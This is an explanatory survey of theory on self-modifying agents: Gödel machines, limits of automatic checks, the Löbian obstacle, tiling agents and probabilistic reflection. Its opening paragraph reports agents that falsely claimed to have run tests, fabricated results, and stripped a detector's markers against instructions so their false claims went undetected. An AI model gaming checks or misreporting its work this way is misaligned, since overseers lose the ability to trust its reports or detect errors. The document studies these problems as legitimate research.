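The developers also reported that an agent gamed its objective. Some agents falsely claimed to have run software tests and produced fake records of the results. The developers asked the system to correct this and scored its attempts with a detector that looked for special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to. The false claims continued, but the detector could no longer detect them. A Gödel machine with the detector's score as its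 utility function could have proved that this change was an improvement, so requiring a proof would not have helped without a better goal.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all an agent's descendants. An agent that scores 35 per cent and whose descendants reach 55 may be a better parent than one that scores 40 but whose descendants reach only 45. This approximates Schmidhuber's idea that a change should be judged by everything it later makes possible, but it relies on the descendants' observed performance, whereas he required a proof. Two other later systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit their own self-improvement procedure.

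### Why no automatic check can be perfect

When a system tests its own proposed changes, the check must eventually accept or reject each one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026) proves that, for programs in general, no such check can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

In their proof, a program's true quality score is 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise, including when it runs forever. Let p be the current program, with a score of 0, and assume that a perfect check exists and always finishes. A standard theorem by Stephen Kleene allows a program to use its own code, so someone can write a program q that runs the check on the proposal to replace p with q, then does the opposite of what the verdict implies.

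| Verdict on q | What q outputs | q's true score | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | The check accepted a change that is no improvement |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | The check rejected a real improvement |

Whichever verdict the check gives is wrong, so a perfect check cannot exist. A search that only has to find one improvement among the proposals, when one exists, must also fail for some source of proposals. The same limit applies to a check that uses random numbers and may err up to a third of the time. Keeping the check secret makes a program like q harder to find, but does not make the check correct.

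Moser and colleagues say that their mathematical tools are classical and that the first result is close to Rice's theorem. The result concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out useful checks or self-improvement. It also does not apply to a check that consults a person, although people make mistakes too.

A check can avoid accepting bad rewrites by rejecting everything, or avoid missing improvements by accepting everything. The Gödel machine is close to the first extreme, because with a sound proof system it accepts only real improvements but must miss infinitely many. In this model, proving that q is better than p requires proving that p never outputs 1, and there may be no such proof if p runs forever.

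The guarantees hold again if the measure of quality is bounded. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the check considers a fixed number of proposals, each of which must arrive within a time limit. The check can then run every candidate for T steps and pick one that scores higher than the current program. The trick with q fails because running the check takes longer than T steps, so q scores 0.

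But the bounded score is only a substitute for the true one, and repeatedly improving it can make the system worse. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which this happens. Here is their construction for six tasks, where a slow answer is correct but arrives after the time limit.

| Accepted updates | Fast correct answers | Slow correct answers | Wrong answers | Bounded score | True score |
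|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another one wrong. The check accepts all three updates, correctly by its own measure. None of the programs is designed to deceive the check, and none refers to itself. The example proves that such a decline is possible but does not show that it is common. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a much longer time limit, which would reveal the lost answers in this case. They leave open how fast quality could fall if the source of the proposals adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

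## The Löbian obstacle: why an agent cannot fully trust a successor that reasons as it does

Before a Gödel machine replaces its own proof searcher, it has to prove that the new one will approve only good changes. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this hard, because it implies that no consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that acts only on proofs therefore cannot show that a successor with an equally strong theory will act well, even if the successor is an exact copy. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) called this the Löbian obstacle. Researchers have found several ways around it, but each has drawbacks.

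### Löb's theorem

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A formal proof is a list of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. Most of this work uses Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers, addition and multiplication. They include the principle of induction: if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every whole number.

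PA is only about numbers, but Gödel found a way to make it describe proofs. Statements and proofs are strings of symbols, and a number can encode any such string, much as a computer stores text. Whether one number encodes a valid proof of the statement encoded by another is then a question of arithmetic. PA can therefore express the claim that some number encodes a proof of A. This claim is written □A and read as "A is provable".

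A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. For a single statement A, soundness means □A → A, or "if A is provable, then A". Löb's theorem shows that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove this implication only if it can prove A. The same holds for any stronger theory whose axioms a computer can list. The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability.

1. Suppose PA proves □A → A.
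2. Let S be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then A". Gödel's methods supply one.
3. If S is provable, so is "if S is provable, then A". PA can also verify the proof of S, so it is provable that S is provable. Together these make A provable. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □S → □A.
4. With step 1, PA proves □S → A.
5. This is equivalent to S, so PA has proved S.
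6. PA can check that proof, so it proves □S.
7. Steps 4 and 6 give A.

If A is the false statement 0 = 1, then □A → A amounts to the claim that PA is consistent (never proves a contradiction). A theory that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that would approve building very similar agents with the same goal, which could then do the same. They called such agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents* explains trust between such agents as the ability to prove that a successor's conclusions will be true.

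Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam, and its goal G is that the reservoir never overflows. It acts once, either by choosing a permanent setting for the gates or by handing control to a successor. It may take an action only if its theory T proves that the action will achieve G. The successor follows the same rule and uses the same theory.

The first agent can prove from the successor's code that the successor will choose some setting b, and only after finding a proof in T of "if b, then G". This shows that "if b, then G" will be provable in T, but to approve the successor, the first agent needs to know that the statement will be true.

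If the first agent knew which setting the successor would choose, it could find and check the proof itself, but then it would be doing the successor's work. A more capable successor is useful because it finds solutions that the first agent has not foreseen, so the first agent has to trust in advance any proof the successor might find.

Löb's theorem prevents the first agent from proving in T that every setting its successor proves safe is in fact safe. Suppose there are 1,000 settings, and T can prove that 10 of them are safe and that the other 990 cause an overflow. For each of the 10, the first agent can prove that the successor would be right to choose it. For each of the 990, the first agent can prove that the setting is dangerous, but not that the successor will never find a proof that the setting is safe. To rule out such a proof, the first agent would have to prove that T is consistent.

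Adding an axiom that T is sound does not help if the axiom also covers the enlarged theory. By Löb's theorem, a theory that includes a general statement of its own soundness proves every statement, including that opening any gate at any time prevents an overflow. The agent would then consider every action justified.

A designer could instead add a special rule that lets the agent build any successor with the same theory and the same rule for acting. The agent would then approve such a successor without having proved that it will achieve G. The agent also could not replace T with a better theory or improve its rule for acting.

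### Trust that runs out

A theory can safely assert the soundness of a weaker one. Let PA₁ be PA with added axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true, and let PA₂ be PA with axioms stating the same about PA₁. Three agents that reason in PA₂, PA₁ and PA can then form a chain in which each trusts the next.

| Agent | Theory | Theories whose proofs it can trust | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
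| A | PA₂ | PA₁ and PA | B |
| B | PA₁ | PA | C |
| C | PA | None as strong as PA | None that relies on PA |

Agent A knows that B will act only if PA₁ proves that the action achieves G. A's axioms state that PA₁'s theorems are true, so A can conclude that B's action will achieve G. B can approve C in the same way. C can still operate the gates, but it cannot approve even an exact copy of itself.

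Each successor can also prove less than its maker. A can prove that PA₁ is consistent, but B cannot, so B has to reject any plan whose safety depends on that fact. Starting with more levels only delays running out of them. An agent with a million levels that rewrites itself once a second would use them all in under 12 days. It would also have a reason to avoid useful changes to save levels.

The first agent could use a stronger theory whose axioms include the soundness of every numbered level. It could then choose how long a chain to start, but its successor would have to use one of the numbered levels, so the chain would still be finite. Ordinals extend this numbering beyond the finite numbers, but any decreasing sequence of ordinals must also end after finitely many steps.

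### Chains without a last agent

In 2013 Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves that the next is consistent. A version of the idea uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent. The theory Tₙ consists of PA and one extra axiom:

If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, PA can prove that n does not encode such a proof. Tₙ therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Every theory in the sequence includes all of PA, so the agents' strength never falls below that of PA.

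For some goals, such as keeping a reservoir from ever overflowing, a successor is reliable enough if its theory is consistent. If the theory wrongly proved that a setting prevents every overflow, the reservoir would overflow at some point. In a world that a computer can simulate exactly, the theory could also prove that this overflow happens, so it would be inconsistent. This argument fails for a goal such as eventually repairing a fault, because there may be no finite calculation that refutes a false claim that the repair will happen.

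Löb's theorem allows the sequence because no agent in it can prove that the sequence continues forever. To do so, an agent would have to prove that ZFC is consistent, which none of these theories can do. If some number κ encoded a contradiction in ZFC, Tκ would add nothing to PA and the chain would end there, like the chain of three agents. Each agent can justify its immediate successor, but its trust depends on a fact about set theory that is unrelated to the dam.

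Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's report presents two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes these as sequences in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. One construction, parametric polymorphism, uses the symbol κ for an unspecified number of remaining levels of trust. The successor needs one level fewer than its maker, but κ has no known value, so the successor can follow the same rule.

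A reader of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a later extension of the method, suspected that the chain was finite because some agent would eventually discover that κ was too small. Another participant replied that these agents never discover anything about κ, so they can always approve another successor. The chain is therefore endless only because the agents cannot determine how much trust remains.

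A separate limitation raised in the same discussion is that the basic tiling agent is a satisficer, which accepts any action it can prove sufficient for its goal. If two gate settings both prevent an overflow but one also cuts off a town's water supply, the agent has no reason to prefer the other. The next step is a "meliorizer", which starts with a fallback plan and replaces it only with one it can prove is better. A maximizer would have to find the best plan, which one participant considered untenable.

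### Weaver's weaker notion of a justified claim

Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, thought the endless chains were clever but had a "nonstandard flavor" that was probably unavoidable. His paper, written after a MIRI workshop on logic in December 2013, begins with simpler cases in which a machine knows that a proof exists but cannot act on that knowledge. Suppose a machine may perform an action once it has proved A, and it builds an assistant that uses the same theory to search for the proof. If the assistant reports success, the machine has learned only that A is provable, so it must check the whole proof itself.

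One remedy is to let the machine act whenever it proves either A or "A is provable". The following table shows where this works.

| What the machine has established | Does the remedy let it act on A? |
|---|---|
| The assistant has proved A | Yes |
| A proof of A exists but is too long to write out | Yes |
| A consists of infinitely many cases, and each case is provable | No |
| Either A is true or A is provable | No |

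Weaver's solution was to reason about whether a statement is assertible, meaning that it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not that justification is a formal proof in a particular theory. His logic permits inferring "A is assertible" from A, but has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". For statements about assertibility, it also drops the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false.

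These restrictions stop self-reference from causing a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, the permitted step implies that L is assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false. If the logic also had the reverse rule, the falsity of L would imply that L is not assertible. But that is L itself, so the theory would contradict itself. Without the reverse rule, this argument does not reach a contradiction.

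Weaver showed how to extend a theory that includes PA so that it proves each of its own theorems assertible and its own consistency assertible. He then added a "box rule", under which any action that A permits is also permitted by "A is assertible". This solves all four cases in the table. For example, if each of infinitely many cases is provable, then each is assertible, and his axioms let the machine conclude that the statement covering all of them is assertible.

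The machine never proves that its theorems are true, so the box rule needs a justification from outside. Weaver supplied one by proving that if the original theory is sound, the extended theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that such a statement is assertible. Because this result assumes the original theory is sound, the designer still has to trust that theory.

The box rule lets a machine use an assistant that only proves theorems. It does not solve the harder problem of a successor that can act, because the first agent has to approve every judgement the successor might make. Weaver suggested avoiding this by restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, so that the new part can think but not act.

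For successors that do act, he used layers of assertibility. Two layers, for instance, mean that it is assertible that the goal is assertible. The first agent may take an action if it can prove that the action makes the goal assertible with κ₁ layers, while the second agent needs only κ₂ layers, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. The first agent knows that whatever the second proves is assertible, which adds one layer to κ₂ and gives the κ₁ layers that the first agent requires.

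The third agent needs one layer fewer than the second, and so on without end. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever. But any finite group of agents could use a list such as 10, 9 and 8 layers, so no contradiction can be proved from the infinite set of requirements. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. Unlike the agents in the descending chain, his all reason in the same theory. But their standard for acting involves numbers with no definite value, and it does not obey the box rule that solved the simpler cases.

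### Löb-safe logics

Philosophers and game theorists often model an agent with a logic of knowledge or belief, in which □A means that the agent knows or believes A. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argued that Löb's theorem makes the most popular of these logics inconsistent for agents that can reason about sentences that refer to themselves. The proof of Löb's theorem needs such a sentence and three principles:

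- The agent draws the consequences of what it knows.
- It knows everything that the logic proves.
- If it knows something, it knows that it knows it.

Standard logics of knowledge also include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. With Löb's theorem, that axiom implies that the agent knows every statement, including false ones. Logics of belief usually have the weaker axiom that the agent does not believe contradictions, but with Löb's theorem, this axiom implies that the agent does believe one.

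Ahrenbach's solution is to give up the third principle, which philosophers call positive introspection, so that an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. He proposes two logics that differ in how they connect belief with knowledge. In one, an agent believes A only if it considers it possible, given its other beliefs, that it knows A. The other requires only that the evidence leaves it possible that the agent knows A. In either logic, an agent can be confident in a belief without claiming that all its beliefs are knowledge.

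This works better for belief than for knowledge. Consider the sentence D, "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true and the agent would not know it, so the agent does not know D. That is what D states, so the logic has proved D. The agent knows everything that the logic proves, so it knows D, which is a contradiction. This argument, a version of the knower paradox, assumes only that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows whatever the logic proves. It does not use positive introspection. Ahrenbach keeps both assumptions, so his logic of knowledge is still inconsistent if it contains sentences like D, and he insists that a realistic agent must be able to express them.

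A proof-based agent also cannot abandon positive introspection. If PA proves a statement, PA also proves that the statement is provable in PA, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Ahrenbach's logics describe an agent whose knowledge works in some other way, and his model does not include successors, so he has not shown that such an agent would tile.

Ahrenbach contrasts his approach with work by Andrew Critch, who kept Löb's theorem and used it to help programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If a proof exists that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate, so the claim that both cooperate is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem,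 it is provable. Critch proved a version of the theorem for programs that can search only for proofs of limited length, so the theorem's effects do not depend on unlimited computing power.

### Whether proof is the right standard

Hibbard objected to making proof the basis of safety. A proof about the real world must start from assumptions, including a prior over possible environments, so its conclusion is no more certain than a statistical estimate. Suppose a machine proves that a plan for the dam has less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing, but its prior leaves out a fault in the gates. If there is a 1 per cent chance the fault exists, and the plan fails half the time when it does, the real risk is about 0.5 per cent, or 5,000 times the proven limit.

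The objection is correct, but proof can still have an advantage when an agent changes itself many times. If each of a billion changes had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the goal, the goal would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. If a billion proofs all rest on the same assumption, the risk that it is false does not grow with the number of changes. With a 1 per cent risk and no other source of error, the goal has a 99 per cent chance of surviving them all.

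MIRI's researchers also replied that they were using proof as a test case for self-trust, not as a design for a real AI. Formal logic gives "reliable reasoning" an exact meaning, which makes it clear where an argument for trusting a successor fails. An agent that relies on statistics would still need some reason to trust its successor's estimates. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, lists trust in more capable successors as a research problem alongside logical uncertainty, the study of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims.

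This reply justifies studying proof-based agents, but it does not show that statistical agents face the same obstacle. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that an agent using probabilities would tile.

### Tiling for agents that maximize expected utility

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, studied that question for agents that act on expected utility and do not need proofs. They say one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other agent, it would not prefer to do so. An agent's properties tile if the agent trusts its future self.

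Many agents fail this test even if their goal never changes. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation will refuse. If the agent foresees this before the toss, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it will pay.

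Demski and colleagues therefore use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations, so it pays the $10. In one version, the agent chooses at the start what it will do for every possible observation. This agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on its behaviour and not on how it is built. Any benefit from a modification must then come from the resulting behaviour, which the agent can choose directly.

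This result takes only a few lines to prove, and Demski and colleagues do not find it very satisfying. The agent makes all its choices in advance, so it has no later decisions to trust. They want a result that meets what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which says that an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

Another version of updateless decision theory chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must choose twice between a green and a red button. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its other choice is red, it expects $4.50 from pressing red and $1 from pressing green. The agent may therefore press red both times, although it could do better by rewriting itself to press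 green both times.

Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this second type will not strictly prefer to modify itself if several assumptions hold. One rules out coordination failures like the one with the buttons. Another is that each modification can change only one later choice and cannot force further modifications. The agent must know that it will make its later choices by the same rule, but it need not know what those choices will be.

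The most demanding assumption is that the agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best available option, before it knows which option that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be without knowing the move. They admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle, because the agent's estimate has to be as good as if it had already identified the best action. An agent with limited computing power might know which rule it will use but misjudge how well it will work.

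The researchers describe their theorems as mathematical sketches. The agent no longer needs a proof that its successor is sound, but it needs accurate expectations about its own future decisions, and the sketches do not explain how it could form them. The researchers expect later work to allow more kinds of modification, but think some limits will remain for agents that learn from experience. If a change permanently affects infinitely many later choices, the agent will never have seen all the consequences.

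## Trusting one's own beliefs with probabilities instead of proofs

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a different way around the Löbian obstacle in the draft *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Christiano had brought the idea to a MIRI workshop, where the four spent a week showing that one version after another failed. The version they settled on assigns a probability to each mathematical sentence, including sentences about those probabilities. It avoids Tarski's undefinability theorem by accepting a very small error, but agents that rely on it can still put off an important task forever.

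### Why a language cannot define its own truth

Suppose a language can describe its own sentences, as arithmetic can when numbers encode them. Suppose it also has a predicate True, for which True('A') holds exactly when A does, where 'A' is the number that encodes A. Gödel's methods then produce a liar sentence, L, which is equivalent to "'L' is not true". Since True('L') holds exactly when L does, L holds exactly when it does not, which is a contradiction. This is the reasoning behind Alfred Tarski's theorem of 1936 that no consistent language of this kind can define its own truth.

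Provability does not lead to the same contradiction, because a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not provable" can be true and have no proof. An agent can therefore describe everything its successor might prove, but it cannot express in a single sentence of its own language that all of it is true.

One standard response to Tarski is to build a tower of languages, each defining truth only for the one below it. Another is to leave some sentences, such as L, neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes the draft's objection that this makes many useful sentences about the system itself undefined, not only strange ones. Assigning these sentences probabilities keeps more information than labeling them undefined.

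### The reflection principle

The probabilities must be coherent, which means that every logically true sentence gets probability 1, every contradiction gets 0, equivalent sentences get the same probability, and P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). Such an assignment is a weighted average over complete, consistent descriptions of a world. For example, if P(A) is 0.6, and B has probability 0.5 given A and 0.25 given not A, then P(B) is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

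The language also contains a symbol for the assignment, so a sentence can mention P('φ'), the probability of φ. Ideally, P(φ) would lie between two fractions a and b exactly when the assignment is certain that it does:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

No coherent assignment can satisfy this principle. Let K be a sentence equivalent to "P('K') is less than 1". If P(K) is less than 1, the assignment must be certain of that, and therefore certain of K, which makes P(K) equal to 1. But if P(K) is 1, the assignment is certain that P('K') is less than 1, and the principle read from right to left implies that P(K) is less than 1.

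Christiano and his colleagues kept only one direction:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

Let H be a sentence equivalent to "P('H') is less than 0.5". The table tries three values for its probability.

| Value of P(H) | What the assignment must be certain of | Values of P(H) this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | P('H') is between 0.39 and 0.41, so H is true | 1 |
| 0.6 | P('H') is between 0.59 and 0.61, so H is false | 0 |
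| 0.5 | P('H') is in every interval around 0.5, however narrow | Anything from 0 to 1 |

The only consistent probability for H is 0.5. The assignment then gives probability 1 to P('H') being between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but probability 0.5 to P('H') being below 0.5. Yudkowsky's post announcing the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, used a threshold of 30 per cent. In that example, the system would assign a probability of about 30 per cent to its own probability being slightly under the threshold, and 70 per cent to its being slightly over.

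Under the weaker principle, P(K) is exactly 1, even though K, the statement that P('K') is less than 1, is false. The assignment is therefore wrong about its own probabilities, but by less than any positive fraction. If it gives any positive probability to P('φ') being between a and b inclusive, then P(φ) is in that range. One of the researchers compared this to programming, where he never relied on exact comparisons between decimal numbers anyway.

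*How to express self-referential probability* adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth instead. It assigns some sentences a range of probabilities, which may be as wide as 0 to 1, rather than an exact one. Christiano's approach gives H a definite probability but leaves slight uncertainty about what that probability is.

### Why the proof gives no algorithm

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* sketches the existence proof, and the table for H is a small model of it. Each coherent assignment has a list of all the true statements of the form "P('φ') is between a and b" about it. It also has a collection, made up of all the coherent assignments that give every statement on that list a probability of 1. For H alone, the collection for 0.4 contains only 1, the collection for 0.6 contains only 0, and the collection for 0.5 contains the whole range. An assignment satisfies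 the reflection principle if it belongs to its own collection.

Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own collection, for all sentences at once. The theorem applies because each collection is non-empty and contains every weighted average of its members, and the collections meet a continuity condition. Weighted averages matter because a rule that jumped straight from 1 to 0 at 0.5, without allowing the range of values between them, would have no fixed point.

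The theorem does not give a method for finding the fixed point. No program could compute it exactly, because it gives probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic. A program that computed it could be used to decide every sentence of arithmetic consistently, which Gödel's work rules out. One early reader objected that the draft had not even shown that the assignment can be defined in the original language. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* takes up Christiano's question of whether a distribution can be reflective about its own defining formula. "Limit-computable" means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have settled.

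### What the principle does not say about successors

Yudkowsky warned in his announcement that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved. Resolving it would require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

Suppose the successor at the dam chooses a gate setting only if it gives a probability above 0.99 to the setting being safe. The first agent needs to conclude that whatever setting the successor chooses will probably be safe. The reflection principle links the probability of a sentence to beliefs about that probability, but it does not guarantee that sentences with high probability tend to be true. H is an extreme counterexample, because the probability of H is 0 given that P('H') is at least 0.5.

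Seen from outside, the principle also holds for each sentence of the assignment, but the assignment cannot be certain of both the general principle and the coherence of its own probabilities. If it were, it could reason that if P('H') were below 0.5, it would be certain of that, so P('H') would be 1, a contradiction. It would conclude that H is false and give it a probability of 0, but the table requires 0.5. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the assignment cannot even give the two claims together a positive probability.

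Another difficulty appeared when readers tried to build an agent on the theory. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P('G') is less than 0.1", so that G has a probability of 0.1. Action A yields 10 unless G is true, and action B yields 5. A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent should take it. But one reader described an assignment of probabilities that seems to meet all the conditions and makes the agent take B. In this assignment, the probability that the agent takes A is 0, and G is more than 50 per cent likely if the agent were to take A, so A is expected to yield less than 5. The reflection principle barely limits beliefs about actions that the agent is sure it will not take.

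### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust is as dangerous as too little. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait until the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that waiting does no harm, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

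Yudkowsky (2013) connected this story with a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves that the next is sound, then none of them is true of the ordinary whole numbers. They can be true only of "nonstandard" number systems, which also contain numbers larger than every ordinary one. Such a theory can prove that an agent presses the button at some step even though no agent presses it at any ordinary step.

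Fallenstein and Soares (2014) derived the paradox in a formal model in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They started from work by Orseau and Ring in which the agent is part of its environment, so it has to predict its future versions as it would anything else in the world. Unlike AIXI, it cannot assume that they will maximize the same utility.

Their agent has a safe fallback policy, which might be to do nothing, and a clever component called the suggester, which they do not fully trust. The suggester may propose an action together with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If the proof fails a verifier's check, the agent uses the fallback. Self-modification is just another action, after which a new policy makes the next choice.

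Suppose the old fallback is worth 0.5. If the agent rewrites itself, there is a 10 per cent chance that something outside interferes with the machine, an outcome worth 0.2. Otherwise the new version runs, and its fallback is worth 0.6. Even if the new version only used its fallback, the rewrite would be worth 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56. To approve the rewrite, the agent still has to prove that the new version will do no worse than the new version's fallback, which means trusting the new version's proofs.

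If both versions of the agent use ZFC, the Löbian obstacle stops the current version from approving the rewrite. Adding an axiom that the shared theory is sound removes the obstacle, but the theory then also proves that the new fallback is no better than any other policy. In the button problem, it proves that waiting is as good as pressing. An agent using ZFC fails to prove this, so it uses its fallback and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and a solution to either problem has to avoid reintroducing the other.

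Gödel machines have a further problem because their fallback is to leave themselves unchanged. A Gödel machine cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept a faulty proof and happen to adopt the best possible policy as a result. The machine therefore cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying the same.

### Repairs for the paradox

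Some of the proof-based chains of agents avoid procrastination. According to *Vingean Reflection*, Herreshoff's original sequence of theories does not, because each agent believes that its successor will achieve the goal. Parametric polymorphism avoids it, and so does a version of the sequence in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent. The sequence built on ZFC is a version of this kind, and it supports trust only for goals such as never letting the reservoir overflow. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, showed that its theories are also true of the ordinary numbers.

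Fallenstein and Soares extended this to agents that maximize discounted utility. If the utility at each step is at most 1 and each step counts half as much as the one before, the total is at most 2, and everything after the first ten steps adds at most 1/512. The agent can then state "this plan is at least as good as the fallback" as a list of finite checks. For every cut-off point, the plan's utility so far plus the most it could still gain must be at least the fallback's total utility up to any time. A false claim fails one of these checks, so consistency is enough to rule it out.

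Discounting also removes the reason to wait. If pressing now is worth 1 and pressing at the next step is worth 0.5, the agent presses now. But discounting changes the agent's goal. A participant in the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* asked whether a wonderful civilization that eventually dies could last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. A discounted utility function implies that some finite length of time is enough.

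Using probabilities does not remove the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares, citing a 2014 note by Fallenstein, report that the 2013 system procrastinates in almost the same way as the proof-based ones. An agent's beliefs can be coherent even if it is certain that it will eventually press the button and also certain, for each step, that it will not press it then, because no finite set of these beliefs is contradictory. One suggestion was to weaken the principle further, so that an agent could not prove that the probability of an eventual press exceeds a certain level.

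Some readers doubted that the paradox matters, because it requires an endless series of agents. If the last chance to press the button is at step 100, the agent at step 100 will press it, and the earlier agents are right to rely on that. The best reply is that a person sees at once that some agent has to press the button, so a theory that doesn't account for this is missing part of good reasoning. This is a good reason to distrust the theory, but only weak evidence that a real machine would keep putting off the press.

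### Logical induction

In 2016 researchers at MIRI led by Scott Garrabrant found a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. Their method, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 0.7 represents a probability of 70 per cent. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time does not grow too steeply. The prices count as good if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

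Suppose the market charges 0.3 for a share in each of a series of claims that some distant digit of π is 7, and a tenth of the claims are true. A trader who sells one share in each claim receives 0.3 and pays out 0.1 on average, so after 1,000 claims it has made about 200, and its profits keep growing. Prices that meet the criterion must eventually move towards 0.1, long before anyone calculates the digits.

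Each day, the algorithm does the following.

1. It adds newly proved theorems to a list and brings another trader into the market.
2. It scales down each trader's orders so that none can lose more than its budget, and combines them, giving later traders less weight.
3. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change smoothly as prices change. If the combined trader is buying, a higher price reduces its possible gain, and at a price of 1 it can gain nothing. This is again a fixed-point argument, but each day it involves finitely many sentences and needs only an approximate answer, so a program can find suitable prices by searching.

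The market handles sentences like H much as the 2013 system does. One example is a series of sentences, one for each day, of the form "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5". If the price stayed at 0.4, every sentence would be true, and a trader could gain 0.6 per share by buying. If it stayed at 0.6, every sentence would be false, and a trader could gain the same amount by selling. The price therefore approaches 0.5.

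The market also comes to trust its later prices. Let φ be a claim, p a probability and w a weight that depends on the price of φ on some later day. The weight is 0 if that price is p or less, 1 if it is well above p, and rises smoothly in between. Then, up to an error that shrinks to zero over time,

today's expected value of φ · w ≥ p · today's expected value of w

where φ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if not. If w is sure to be 1 for p = 0.9, for example, today's price for φ must be about 0.9 or more. The smooth weight is what makes this possible. With a sharp cut-off at 0.5, a sentence like H would be false whenever its price reached the cut-off. With the smooth weight, a price barely above 0.5 counts for almost nothing.

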